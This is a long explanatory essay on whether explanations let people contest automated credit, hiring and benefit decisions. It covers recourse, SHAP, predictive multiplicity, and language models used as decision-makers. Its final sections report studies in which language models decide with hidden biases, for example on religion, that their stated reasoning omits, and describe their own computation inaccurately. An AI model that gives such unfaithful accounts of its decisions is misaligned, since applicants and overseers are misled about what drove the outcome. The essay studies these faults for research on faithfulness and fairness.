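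That safety may not extend to models nobody has trained yet. On the larger Give Me Some Credit dataset, the same method's advice satisfied all 24 models for every applicant tested, but never satisfied all of 50 further models. Another method, designed to cover a range of possible models, satisfied all 50 in 99% of cases. But that method did much worse on German Credit, so neither method is a safe default.

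Advice can also stop working when many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that screens software engineers with a model. The model has learned that good candidates tend to have a master's degree or a busy record on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Studying for a degree makes people better engineers, but a busy record is easy to fake with a tool that posts something every day. Once enough rejected candidates do so, the record no longer predicts skill and the retrained model stops using it. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala and Gupta, 2026) gives a similar example from lending, in which people open dummy credit-card accounts to raise their scores without becoming any more likely to repay.

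König and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation based on real college grades. They generated advice, let rejected applicants follow it, and refitted the model on a mixture of old and new data. The acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% among people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals. It fell just as far with a method that models causal links between features but still aims only to change the prediction. Advice that aimed to improve the grades themselves led to no drop. The researchers had made gaming the model easier than improving grades, which put counterfactuals at a disadvantage, but gaming is often easier in practice too.

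Real improvement does not guarantee acceptance either. In another of their examples, rejected candidates earn a degree and become more capable, but remain less capable on average than earlier graduates. The model cannot distinguish the two groups, so once the new graduates make up a fifth of the data, it rejects everyone with a degree.

Where places are limited, advice can fail even if the model isn't retrained. If a lender can fund only a fixed share of applicants, those who improve enough to reach the threshold raise it. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) proposes giving applicants targets above the current threshold. Applicants can succeed more often with personal targets than with a common one, but reaching them takes more effort. In one version, the lender also decides whom to advise against trying. A higher income would put Anna only 20 points above the threshold,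 so a modest rise in the threshold would leave her below it again, while removing the entry would put her 70 points above.

All these results come from simulations, historical datasets or invented tasks. In 2019, Barocas and colleagues called for data on what refused applicants do and which paths work, but none of these later studies followed real borrowers through a second application.

### Conditions and guarantees

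Lenders could at least state the conditions under which their advice holds. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample card for a model trained on German loan data. The card's advice to a refused applicant is to open a savings account and build up 100 marks. Saving more is fine and housing makes no difference, but the advice no longer holds if she opens a checking account, and it may fail if her job or number of dependants changes. A lender could use a card like this to warn Anna not to switch banks. But the card would not cover any model that later replaces the current one.

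Ceccon and Radanović (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, try to give advice that stays valid over a set period by predicting how other applicants will respond to theirs. Wachter and colleagues had suggested a simpler remedy, in which a lender could keep using the old model for an applicant who received advice, or agree by contract to approve her if she meets the stated terms in time. The lender would then bear the risk of a changed model, and would have a good reason to stop giving advice that people can satisfy with a dummy credit card.

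## Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Anna does not need recourse, because the lender refused her by mistake and she wants it to reverse the decision. An explanation can help her only if she learns something from it about the model that bears on her case.

### What an explanation rules out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther and colleagues define what it takes to learn something about a model from an explanation. They begin with the class F of all models that the lender might be using, as far as the applicant knows. When she hears her result, she can cross out every model that would have given her a different one. An explanation may let her cross out more. If f is the lender's model and x₀ her data, the two remaining sets are

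F_predict = the models g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = the models in F_predict for which the same explanation would be true

There are only eight kinds of applicant, so Anna can count the ways a lender could decide which kinds to approve. There are 2⁸ = 256, and she is refused in 128 of them. If she learns that a higher income would have got her the loan, 64 remain possible.

An explanation can rule out a few models and still be worthless. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions, such as "Is the income above 30,000 euros?", and gives everyone who ends up in the same group the same score. The gradient, which measures how fast the score changes as each feature moves away from the person's own value, is therefore almost always zero for a tree. Someone who learns that it is zero can rule out only trees that have a cut-off exactly at one of her own values.

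Günther and colleagues therefore ask for more. Draw a random sample S of other people and list every combination of results that the models in F_predict could give them. The explanation is informative if, for some samples, F_explain no longer allows all of these combinations:

Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

This standard is easy to meet. An explanation meets it even if it determines the results only for people extremely similar to the applicant, as long as such people can appear in the sample.

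Many explanations fail to clear it when the model may be arbitrarily complex. Besides gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals, the paper covers anchors. An anchor is a rule that goes with a certain result, stated together with its precision, the share of people satisfying the rule who get that result. "Has a debt-collection entry" is an anchor for Anna's refusal with a precision of 75%, and "has an entry and an income of 30,000 euros or less" is one with 100%. The results apply to numerical features that can take any combination of values:

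| Explanation | Uninformative if the model can be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | a function whose gradient is bounded and changes gradually, or a polynomial with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
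| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |

Anchors with 100% precision are informative even for trees of any depth, because every case in the region they cover gets the same result. Counterfactuals that are certain to be the nearest are also informative, because anyone closer to the applicant than the counterfactual must get the same result as she did. But programs that search for counterfactuals usually return a close one without proving it is the closest.

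The proof for SHAP uses the fact that an applicant's attributions depend only on the model's average score and its scores for combinations of feature values that share at least one value with her, since the calculation keeps some of her features fixed. If the features are exact incomes and exact account ages, a random sample will almost certainly contain nobody who shares a value with her. For any other model g that gives her the same score, we can build a new tree from the lender's tree. We cut out a box around each person in the sample, small enough to contain none of the applicant's own values. We then give the people in the boxes the scores that g gives them, and adjust some other scores to restore the average. The new tree gives the applicant the same SHAP values as the lender's tree and gives everyone in the sample the same results as g, so she cannot rule those results out. A tree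 of limited depth doesn't have enough branches for this once the sample is large.

Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the same construction works for any finite number of them. But the theorem assumes that people want to rule out models with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations together could make some models improbable.

These results matter even though every real tree has a limited depth, because the applicant has to know the limit to make use of it, and a list of reasons in a refusal letter does not include it. The researchers conclude that explanations should come with information about how complex the model is. This may not be enough when features are correlated. If two features always have the same value, SHAP can be uninformative even for very simple models, because it also depends on scores for combinations of values that no real person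 has.

### Whether a change would raise the score

Anna has more specific questions, such as whether a higher income would raise her score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions can answer them. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A complete method guarantees the same exact sum as SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model simply adds up a separate contribution from each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own contribution. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the reference to the person.

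Suppose someone looks at the attribution for income and has to say whether the score rises or falls as income goes up slightly. Let the specificity be her chance of being right, in the worst case, when the score rises, and the sensitivity her chance of being right, in the worst case, when it falls. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 50% for each, and always answering "rises" gives 100% and 0%. No way of reading the attributions does better than these two strategies.

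The reason is that attributions depend on a comparison with a reference that may be far away. For any attribution and any behaviour near the person, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both, because its scores further away can make up the difference. Two models can therefore have the same attribution for income even though a raise helps in one and hurts in the other. Something similar happens even with Anna's simple formula. If the reference is an approved applicant who also has a debt-collection entry, Anna's own entry gets an attribution of zero, yet removing it would add 250 points. People do mistake an attribution near zero for a lack of effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

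The theorem concerns the worst case, so explanations could be more reliable for real models. To test this, the team trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, though not on images, and the researchers saw no way to tell in advance where they would work.

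Their alternative is to test the model on changed data. Checking with over 90% reliability whether a model reacts to small changes in any of ten features takes about 20,000 runs under their assumptions. A lender can do that easily, but an applicant limited to a handful of queries can't. Anna, however, needs only one query to find out what her score would be without the entry.

### Two standards for a correct decision

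If the lender gave Anna its formula, she would know everything about the model. She still couldn't tell from the formula whether the refusal was wrong, because that also depends on the facts about her and on how often people like her repay.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a decision can be correct. A normatively correct decision fits what the lender ultimately cares about, so it approves exactly those applicants who will repay. An epistemically correct decision is the best one the lender could make from the features alone. It approves an applicant if

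p(x) > τ

where x stands for her true feature values, p(x) for the true share of people with those values who repay, and τ for the threshold. The actual decision uses the model's estimate and the values on file instead.

If a lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, refusing an applicant whose features justify only an 85% chance is epistemically correct. The refusal is also normatively incorrect if she would have repaid. Nobody knows whether Anna would have repaid, so nobody knows whether refusing her was normatively correct. But her true data have no collection entry, and if the lender's model is right about people with such data, refusing her was epistemically incorrect.

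Both standards are the lender's own, and people can also object to the standards themselves, including where the threshold is set. Freiesleben and colleagues set such objections aside because they expect most disputes to end in negotiation and think a lender will find it hard to reject an argument based on its own principles.

### An error somewhere nearby

Other researchers had hoped that people could catch mistakes by comparing explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea on the German Credit data with a very deep decision tree. The tree refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME gave the loan amount a positive weight, meaning that asking for more money counted in favor of creditworthiness.

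Two almost identical applications should get the same answer, so at least one of this tree's two answers is a mistake. But the mistake may be the approval at 1,382 marks, in which case the refusal was right. The paper illustrates this with an invented lender whose applicants differ only in a number x, which is also their chance of repaying. The threshold for getting a loan should be 0.5, but the lender's faulty model approves everyone between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.2 can correctly point out that the model would wrongly approve someone at 0.26, but she should still be refused because she is below the threshold too.

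A LIME weight with the wrong sign is even weaker evidence, because it shows only that some nearby estimate is off, which may not affect any decision. The paper reaches a similar conclusion about anchors that clash with what people consider a good reason. Common sense can also be wrong. For example, a lender may treat applicants aged 17 and 18 very differently for legal reasons, and very high incomes sometimes go with irregular self-employment.

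The German Credit example is extreme. The researchers picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual, and their tree was right only 68% of the time on a dataset in which 70% of borrowers were good risks. Anna's explanation, by contrast, sounds reasonable, because a low income and an unpaid debt are ordinary reasons to refuse a loan. She can spot the mistake only because she knows she has no such debt.

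Huang and Grote set a lower bar. They require a person contesting a decision to have only evidence that should trigger a review, not evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. By that standard, the applicant who asked for 1,344 marks has a good case, because a loan officer who saw the jump at 1,382 ought to look at the file. But most models make errors somewhere, so a lender that reviewed every decision with an error nearby might end up reviewing most of its decisions.

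### Wrong data on file

Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal: incorrect feature values, disagreement among equally good models, and relevant facts that the model ignored. Anna's evidence is of the first kind. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a refusal was epistemically incorrect if the model decides correctly on correct data, the applicant can prove that her true values differ from those on file, and the true values would lead to an approval. A lender can hardly deny that its model is reliable, since it uses the model for all its other applicants. Anna has to prove that the debt belongs to her namesake. With that corrected, the formula gives her 550 points, which is enough for approval.

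An error is a reason to reverse the refusal only if correcting it changes the outcome. If the entry were hers and the lender had instead got the age of her account wrong, correcting the age would move her from 300 points to 250, and she would still be refused.

She can do all this without an attribution or a counterfactual, but she needs to see the data on her file and find out what the model does with the right data. Huang and Grote reach much the same view using an invented example, in which a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The high ratio might result from a clerical slip, an outdated figure or a wrong formula. They suggest that the bank show applicants their records, ask them to confirm every item, and rerun the application after any correction.

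They say this would guarantee that every error is found, which seems too optimistic. Aisha knows her own income and debts, but she won't notice a wrong formula unless the bank also shows her how it calculated the ratio. An error can also be harder to prove than to notice. Anna may need the debt register's help to show that an entry under her name is about somebody else.

### When an equally good model disagrees

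Suppose that Anna's lender had also considered a second model with the same threshold, which was right about past borrowers equally often:

score = 460 + 100·I − 60·D + 90·L

It gives Anna 490 points and approves her, even with the false entry. This is predictive multiplicity, and it arises because any model that makes mistakes could, in principle, have made them about other people. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) compares the developer's choice between such models to a coin flip. Researchers call the whole collection of comparably good models a Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as

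R(ε) = all models f with error(f) ≤ error(f₀) + ε

where f₀ is a reference model with satisfactory performance and ε is the extra error one is willing to tolerate.

Freiesleben and colleagues prefer to define the set by how its models come about. They start with the lender's own procedure for building a model and draw its more or less arbitrary choices, such as the random seed, again at random. The resulting models have equal claims to be right, they argue, unless the lender has a good reason to prefer the one it chose. For a given applicant, they then prove that

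chance that a randomly drawn model decides wrongly ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

Some models approve her and the others refuse her. Only one of those decisions is correct, so all the models in one group are wrong. The number of wrong models is therefore at least the size of the smaller group.

Suppose 30 out of 100 models approve an applicant. The chance of a wrong decision is 30% if she should be refused and 70% if she should be approved, and the theorem doesn't establish which is correct. If she is refused, the split shows that her result depended partly on luck, but not that she should have had the loan. An approval with the same split would be just as uncertain, but the applicant would be unlikely to challenge it.

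A single favourable model is even weaker evidence, because such models are easy to find. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) reports an exhaustive search for small decision trees on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants. The search found over two million comparably accurate trees, and 52% of the defendants received different predictions from at least two of them. If one differing prediction were enough to contest a result, about half of these defendants could do so. This is why Freiesleben and colleagues want the models drawn at random and without regard to the applicant's data.

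A lender that always gave way to a more generous model would also change its policy. Anna's lender and the second model disagree about three kinds of applicant. The last column assumes, as before, that half of the applicants have the higher income, a fifth have an entry and half have an old account:

| I | D | L | Lender's model | Second model | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 500, approve | 460, refuse | 20% |
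| 0 | 1 | 1 | 300, refuse | 490, approve | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 450, refuse | 500, approve | 5% |

If the lender switched to the second model, it would approve Anna and refuse people with clean records, low incomes and new accounts. If it kept its own model but also approved everyone the second one approved, approvals would rise from 85% to 95% of applicants, which would in effect lower its threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues base their account on the lender's own standards, including its choice of threshold, so it is hard to see how the account could require this.

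Even when two models are equally accurate overall, one can be better for a particular group. Anna's lender could count how many past borrowers with the same three values as hers repaid. With three yes-or-no features, that might show which model is better for borrowers like her, but with twenty features there may be no exact matches. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) reports that much of the research on this problem recommends combining several models instead. It also describes Reconcile, a procedure that can produce accurate and consistent predictions. Fairness can be another reason to prefer one model. According to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a model picked at random from the set may discriminate much more than the least discriminatory one.

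The lender still owes its customers some answer. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) adopts the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for cases where one model denies a loan that an equally accurate one would grant. It adds that predictions vary most near the threshold and that this variation disproportionately affects people from minority groups. The reasons also vary between models. Under the lender's model, SHAP counts Anna's entry against her far more than her income, by 180 points to 80, but under the second model income counts slightly more, by 50 points to 48. Caraker and colleagues' proof about feature rankings requires only this kind of conflict between equally good models.

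Sending such cases to a person seems more reasonable than reversing the decisions automatically, and Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend it. They would give each applicant a conflict ratio, the share of models in the minority, which runs from 0 to 0.5. When the ratio is high, they advise organisations not to rely on the model alone.

Anna could not calculate this ratio herself, because it requires the lender's training data and many retrained models. The lender could do so with modest effort. In a test with invented data, 200 models trained on resampled data gave a good estimate. But 10,000 models trained on identical data, with only the random seed varied, missed much of the disagreement, so a lender could use that method to report little conflict. The ratio also depends on the tolerance, which is how much less accurate than the best model the other models may be. In an experiment on employment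 data, the best model was right 77.6% of the time and the researchers accepted models up to ten percentage points worse, so a lender could fairly object that the models were not equally good.

The second model doesn't matter in Anna's case. The theorem assumes that the data are correct, but hers contain a false entry. Once the lender removes it, both models give her 550 points.

### Facts the model never considered

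An applicant can also accept the data and the model but point to something the model doesn't take into account. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student who answers a professor's accusation of cheating with handwritten notes and earlier drafts. They call this overruling evidence if taking it into account would change the decision. Similarly, a borrower with an income of 29,900 euros might show the lender a signed contract for a better-paid job. Overruling evidence is often the closest anyone can get to showing that a decision was normatively incorrect, because nobody can observe a future repayment.

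They support the idea with the philosophical principle that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence, and with a theorem. According to the theorem, a lender who knew the true probabilities could never increase the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions by using additional features. However, if every error counts equally, this is guaranteed only for a threshold of 50%.

A lender that requires a 90% chance of repayment would approve everyone in a group with a 91% chance, and would be wrong about 9% of them. If new evidence splits the group into halves with chances of 93% and 89%, the lender refuses the second half, most of whom would have repaid, and is now wrong about 48% of the whole group. A 90% threshold makes sense if an unpaid loan is nine times as bad for the lender as a lost customer, and with errors weighted that way, the new evidence slightly reduces the lender's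 losses. So more evidence serves the lender's aims but doesn't necessarily reduce unjust refusals.

The lender's model has no weight for a signed contract, so the applicant has to argue how much it should count, and the two sides end up negotiating. Applicants will also submit only the evidence that helps them, whereas the principle requires all of it. A lender can allow for that, as people do when reading job applications, but it needs someone with the time and authority to use their judgement.

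Huang and Grote's invented patient, Yaojun, shows how an explanation can help people find such evidence. A hospital's model predicts that he is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that he would not be if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, so this pattern makes sense. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation does not prove the prediction wrong, but he can use it to work out which of his many medical facts to bring up. To connect the explanation to his thalassemia, he has to know a good deal about diet, iron and his own illness.

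### Discrimination

The argument that explanations reveal only nearby errors applies to mistaken predictions. It doesn't cover discrimination, where relying on a feature such as race can itself be wrong. If an employer's program rejected someone who would have got an interview had he been white, he doesn't need to prove that he would have been good at the job. Huang and Grote think such a counterfactual is enough to justify demanding a new decision. Freiesleben and colleagues don't analyze ethical objections of this kind, so the two papers are compatible.

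Huang and Grote hold that applicants should be able to rely on any counterfactual that involves a forbidden feature, even if another one is nearer or the employer reports a different one. In one of their examples, an applicant would have got the job with one more year of experience, and would also have got it if he were white.

Checking every characteristic for bias is laborious because the search has to cover combinations too. A model may treat being white and being a man as irrelevant on their own but favour white men. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to test.

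An explanation may also not be enough to show that a decision was wrong when the decision relied on a feature that is not itself forbidden. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. A counterfactual could show that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also have to show that his illness caused the bad result and that the illness had little to do with how well he could do the work. Another applicant might receive the same explanation and have no case, if illness had affected his work in the past.

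Behm may not have realised at first that his illness was connected to the test. Huang and Grote therefore propose giving people a case worker who knows the model and earlier disputes, and who can suggest what to ask, much as a doctor asks about habits that a patient didn't think to mention. They admit that this would be expensive. Some critics of a right to explanation would rather have independent institutions test the models, but Huang and Grote object that this gives the affected person no role.

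## Decisions made with language models

Anna's lender would normally need a person or a separate method to turn a score into reasons. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, produces text, so it can both refuse an application and write the justification. If the lender gave Anna's file to one, she might get a courteous letter that discusses her income, her bank account and the debt-collection entry. It would read as though someone had weighed her case, even if it left out the deciding factor.

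### Where language models take part

British asylum cases are the clearest example of live use. The Home Office, the interior ministry, runs two tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), a briefing by the digital-rights campaign group Open Rights Group. One answers caseworkers' questions about country policy and has been in full use since July 2025. The other followed in April 2026 and summarises the transcript of the claimant's interview. In *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the minister responsible, Norris, said that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim. Norris also reported that staff with the tool in the pilot got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average.

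A summary can still change the outcome by leaving something out. Home Office experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, and claimants are not told the tool exists. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that 45 of 203 checked summaries failed. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary, so a mistake like the one in Anna's file could go unnoticed.

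Lenders mostly use language models for tasks surrounding the lending decision, not for the decision itself. *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), a speech by a European Central Bank supervisor, lists IT, document analysis and customer-facing work as the main areas where banks deploy generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or other content. For credit scoring, the 13 banks studied in *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) mainly used models based on decision trees. The American instalment lender Affirm has moved further from traditional scoring. Its new model, live at US checkouts, is a transformer, the network design that language models use, according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can't See* (2026). But transformers can also process other kinds of data, so the design alone doesn't make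 Affirm's model a language model.

The EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers and found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Some were building assistants for underwriting, which means deciding whom to insure and at what price. According to *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, systems already in production include chatbots that give information about claims, and wider use in underwriting and claims is three to five years away.

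Bank executives describe a larger role for AI. *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in which 82% said their organisations already used generative AI for decision-making, and 76% expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. The research came from SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks. "For decision-making" could also include drafting memos for loan officers, which would fit better with what the European supervisors saw.

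There is less evidence on hiring and benefits. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) mentions in passing that screening job applications is a growing use of language models. Experiments on benefits have used agencies' published rules and provide little evidence of what agencies do.

### The text and the computation behind it

A language model handles text as tokens, which are mostly words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Asked to decide about Anna, it might first write that her income is modest, that her account is old and that an unpaid debt outweighs both, and then write "refuse". Researchers call the text leading up to the decision a chain of thought. Since every new token depends on all the text before it, the chain of thought can influence the decision.

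If the lender now asks why, the model writes a reason. It writes this after the refusal, so the reason cannot have influenced the decision. The reason may repeat the chain of thought or be a new explanation that merely fits the result.

The computation turned Anna's file into a high probability of the word "refuse". It consists of an enormous number of multiplications and additions and can draw on anything in the file, including details that appear in neither text. A chain of thought may be necessary for reaching an answer but still omit some of what went into it.

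*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* distinguishes two faults in explanations. An incomplete explanation omits factors that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites factors that didn't. In the paper's example, a model must choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a compassionate 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman who enjoys helping people, and it gives the woman 74%. If her sex contributed to that figure but the explanation mentions only her problem-solving skills, the explanation is incomplete. It is also unsound if those skills made no difference.

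### Changing one detail

Nobody can check a chain of thought against the computation simply by reading it. But researchers can change a detail that shouldn't matter, run the model again, and see whether the decision changes and whether the text mentions the detail. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this for seven language models that acted as loan officers, recruiters and university admissions officers. Their procedure works as follows:

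1. A separate language model reads 30 applications and suggests details that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's religion.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without it or with its opposite.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. Where the two decisions differ, another language model checks whether the reasoning cites the detail as a factor.

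The effect of a detail is

Δ = approval rate with the detail − approval rate without it

The researchers report a hidden bias if the effect is statistically significant and the reasoning cites the detail in at most 30% of the pairs with different decisions. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

One pair of applications differed only in a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and refused the other. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a minor problem in the approval and an insurmountable one in the refusal, and gave religion as a reason in neither.

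One pair of applications that differ only in the applicant's religion proves little, because a language model can answer the same question differently on two tries. But if religion had no effect, chance would produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, or about 90 extra approvals. It mentioned religion in its reasoning in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

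The loan test found these hidden biases:

| Detail that raised approvals | Models affected, out of 7 | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | 5 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Good English | 3 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| Formal writing | 2 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Minority ethnicity | 2 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | 1 | 3.7 |

In the hiring test, which used 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions, five models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names. The effects were 3 to 5 points, smaller than the 6 to 12 points an earlier study found with the same résumés. Arcuschin and colleagues note that this difference fits the earlier study's finding that writing out a chain of thought reduces the bias.

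The researchers tested their method by planting biases in a model's instructions. The method found 85% of the biases that the model was told to keep out of its reasoning, and correctly flagged none of those that the model was told to state openly. Some of the results are less certain than this test suggests, because the altered applications may differ in more than the intended detail, and the 95% confidence interval includes zero for a third of the reported effects. All seven models also date from 2025.

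The test counts a model as citing a detail even when the model calls that detail irrelevant, so a model that used ethnicity but denied doing so would pass. Grok 4.1 Fast had few hidden biases, partly because it mentioned race and sex so often. In loan cases, it would note an applicant's background and call it "irrelevant to financial underwriting".

Researchers can also run the test in the other direction, by supplying information that a model cited as missing. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tried this with small open models and quiz questions. The "candidates" were possible answers, each with a short profile. A model might rule out a film on the grounds that its profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi then added a sentence with a date of death and asked again. As a control, he added an unrelated sentence of similar length.

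In one of three set-ups, the missing fact alone changed the model's choice about 3.6 times as often as the unrelated sentence alone did. In the other two, the difference was not statistically significant. The most robust result was that an unrelated sentence had more effect in the profile of the candidate the model had named than in another candidate's profile. The stated reasons therefore seem to show where the model's choice is sensitive, but they are a less reliable guide to why. About 32% of specific rejections cited a fact as missing when the profile contained it.

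### Explaining what another system decided

A lender could keep its scoring formula and use a language model only to write the letters explaining its decisions. The model would then receive the real reasons for each decision and would only need to report them.

A language model can still get the reasons for a decision wrong. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined accounts that language models wrote of unfavourable predictions. The models copied at least 90% of the applicants' data correctly. When they got a factor's direction wrong, they usually presented something in the person's favour as a reason against them, as if Anna's letter had counted her old bank account against her. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support the unfavourable prediction, a model would invent a reason. These errors depended on which factors mattered in a case, so they could affect some groups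 more than others. In one comparison, the accounts named the most important factor correctly for 65% of women and 90% of men.

Even a correct reason may not help an applicant. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family that applies for public housing in the United States. Its assets exceed the limit of 100,000 dollars, and it also owns a home it could live in. Either fact is enough for a refusal. A language model given the rules and the application correctly explained that the family had too many assets. But if the family reduces its assets and applies again, the agency will refuse it because of the home. Unlike Anna, who could pass her lender's threshold by changing either of two features, this family has to change both.

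The experiment covered 20 language models and seven sets of rules. Three were for American food assistance, public housing and student aid, and four were for access to software. When several rules independently blocked a request, 37% of the explanations that fully stated a correct reason cited only facts that the person could change in any way and still be refused. The strongest models gave workable explanations for 92 to 99% of requests with several possible grounds for refusal. But performance fell as the number of obstacles rose, and with four or more, six of nine runs with reasoning models dropped below 80%.

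It helped to ask the model to list every rule that blocked the request. It also helped to change the question in quality checks. A strong language model caught the failures when asked whether acting on the reasons would work, whereas a model asked whether the reasons were correct passed nearly everything. The cases were constructed by sampling evenly from all possible combinations of facts, so we can't use the rates to estimate how many real applicants would get bad advice.

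### Tracing the computation

Another approach is to look inside the model. In circuit tracing, researchers try to find the internal parts that contributed to one particular output and discard the rest. Anthropic's version, as *WASD* (2026) describes it, builds a replacement model that approximates the original but has more readable units, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing. For a given prompt, the method produces a graph that leads from the prompt's words, through the active units, to the next token.

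Each arrow in the graph has a weight. As *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) sets out, it depends on two quantities:

influence of s on t = aₛ · wₛ→ₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of unit s, and wₛ→ₜ is the strength of its connection to t, which may be another unit or the output. A unit that is inactive for this prompt contributes nothing, however strong its connections.

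Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path combined the numbers' rough sizes into a total somewhere near 92, while a parallel path combined the last digits, 6 and 9, into a total ending in 5. Together they led to 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, but it doesn't describe the paths in the trace.

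Tracing a loan decision would be much harder. Each graph explains one token, and a decision about Anna could follow hundreds of tokens of reasoning. The replacement model only approximates the original, so some of what it shows may not be true of the original. Findings from one prompt may also not apply to another. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for one simple sentence task, the parts involved partly overlap across languages but exchange different signals.

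Someone also has to work out what the units mean. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes this as labour-intensive and proposes having language models do it. *ADAG* (2026) automates more of the process by selecting the important units, grouping those with similar roles and having a language model describe the groups. But the explanation of the computation is then itself written by a language model, so it needs checking too.

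Most lenders couldn't make such a trace anyway, because it requires access to the model's internals. Machado points out that generative systems often come from a few outside providers and are not fully transparent to the firms that use them. A provider or an auditor with access could learn something useful from a trace. Arcuschin and colleagues cite earlier work that found that internal representations of demographic characteristics drove biases similar to the ones they measured. But even the best trace would not show that the debt attributed to Anna belongs to someone else.

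### Whether an unreliable reason is better than none

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that written reasons are useful evidence despite their faults. If an explanation reflects how a model decides, they reason, it should help an observer predict the model's answers in similar cases. They had 18 language models answer questions such as whether an employee would soon quit or a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Five other language models then predicted what each would answer about a person who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is

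gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A is the share of correct predictions. If explanations raise it from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%, because a quarter of the mistakes have gone.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11 to 37%. A model's own explanations were also slightly more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about the model itself, beyond a plausible argument for its answer.

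For most models, 6 to 9% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer, and for the smallest models up to 15% did. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Explanations of income predictions were no more misleading when race or sex was changed. This result is compatible with the bias reported in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, because a bias that shifts approvals by 3 percentage points changes too few decisions to have much effect on average predictability. An explanation can help people predict what a model usually does and still omit the factor that mattered in one applicant's case.

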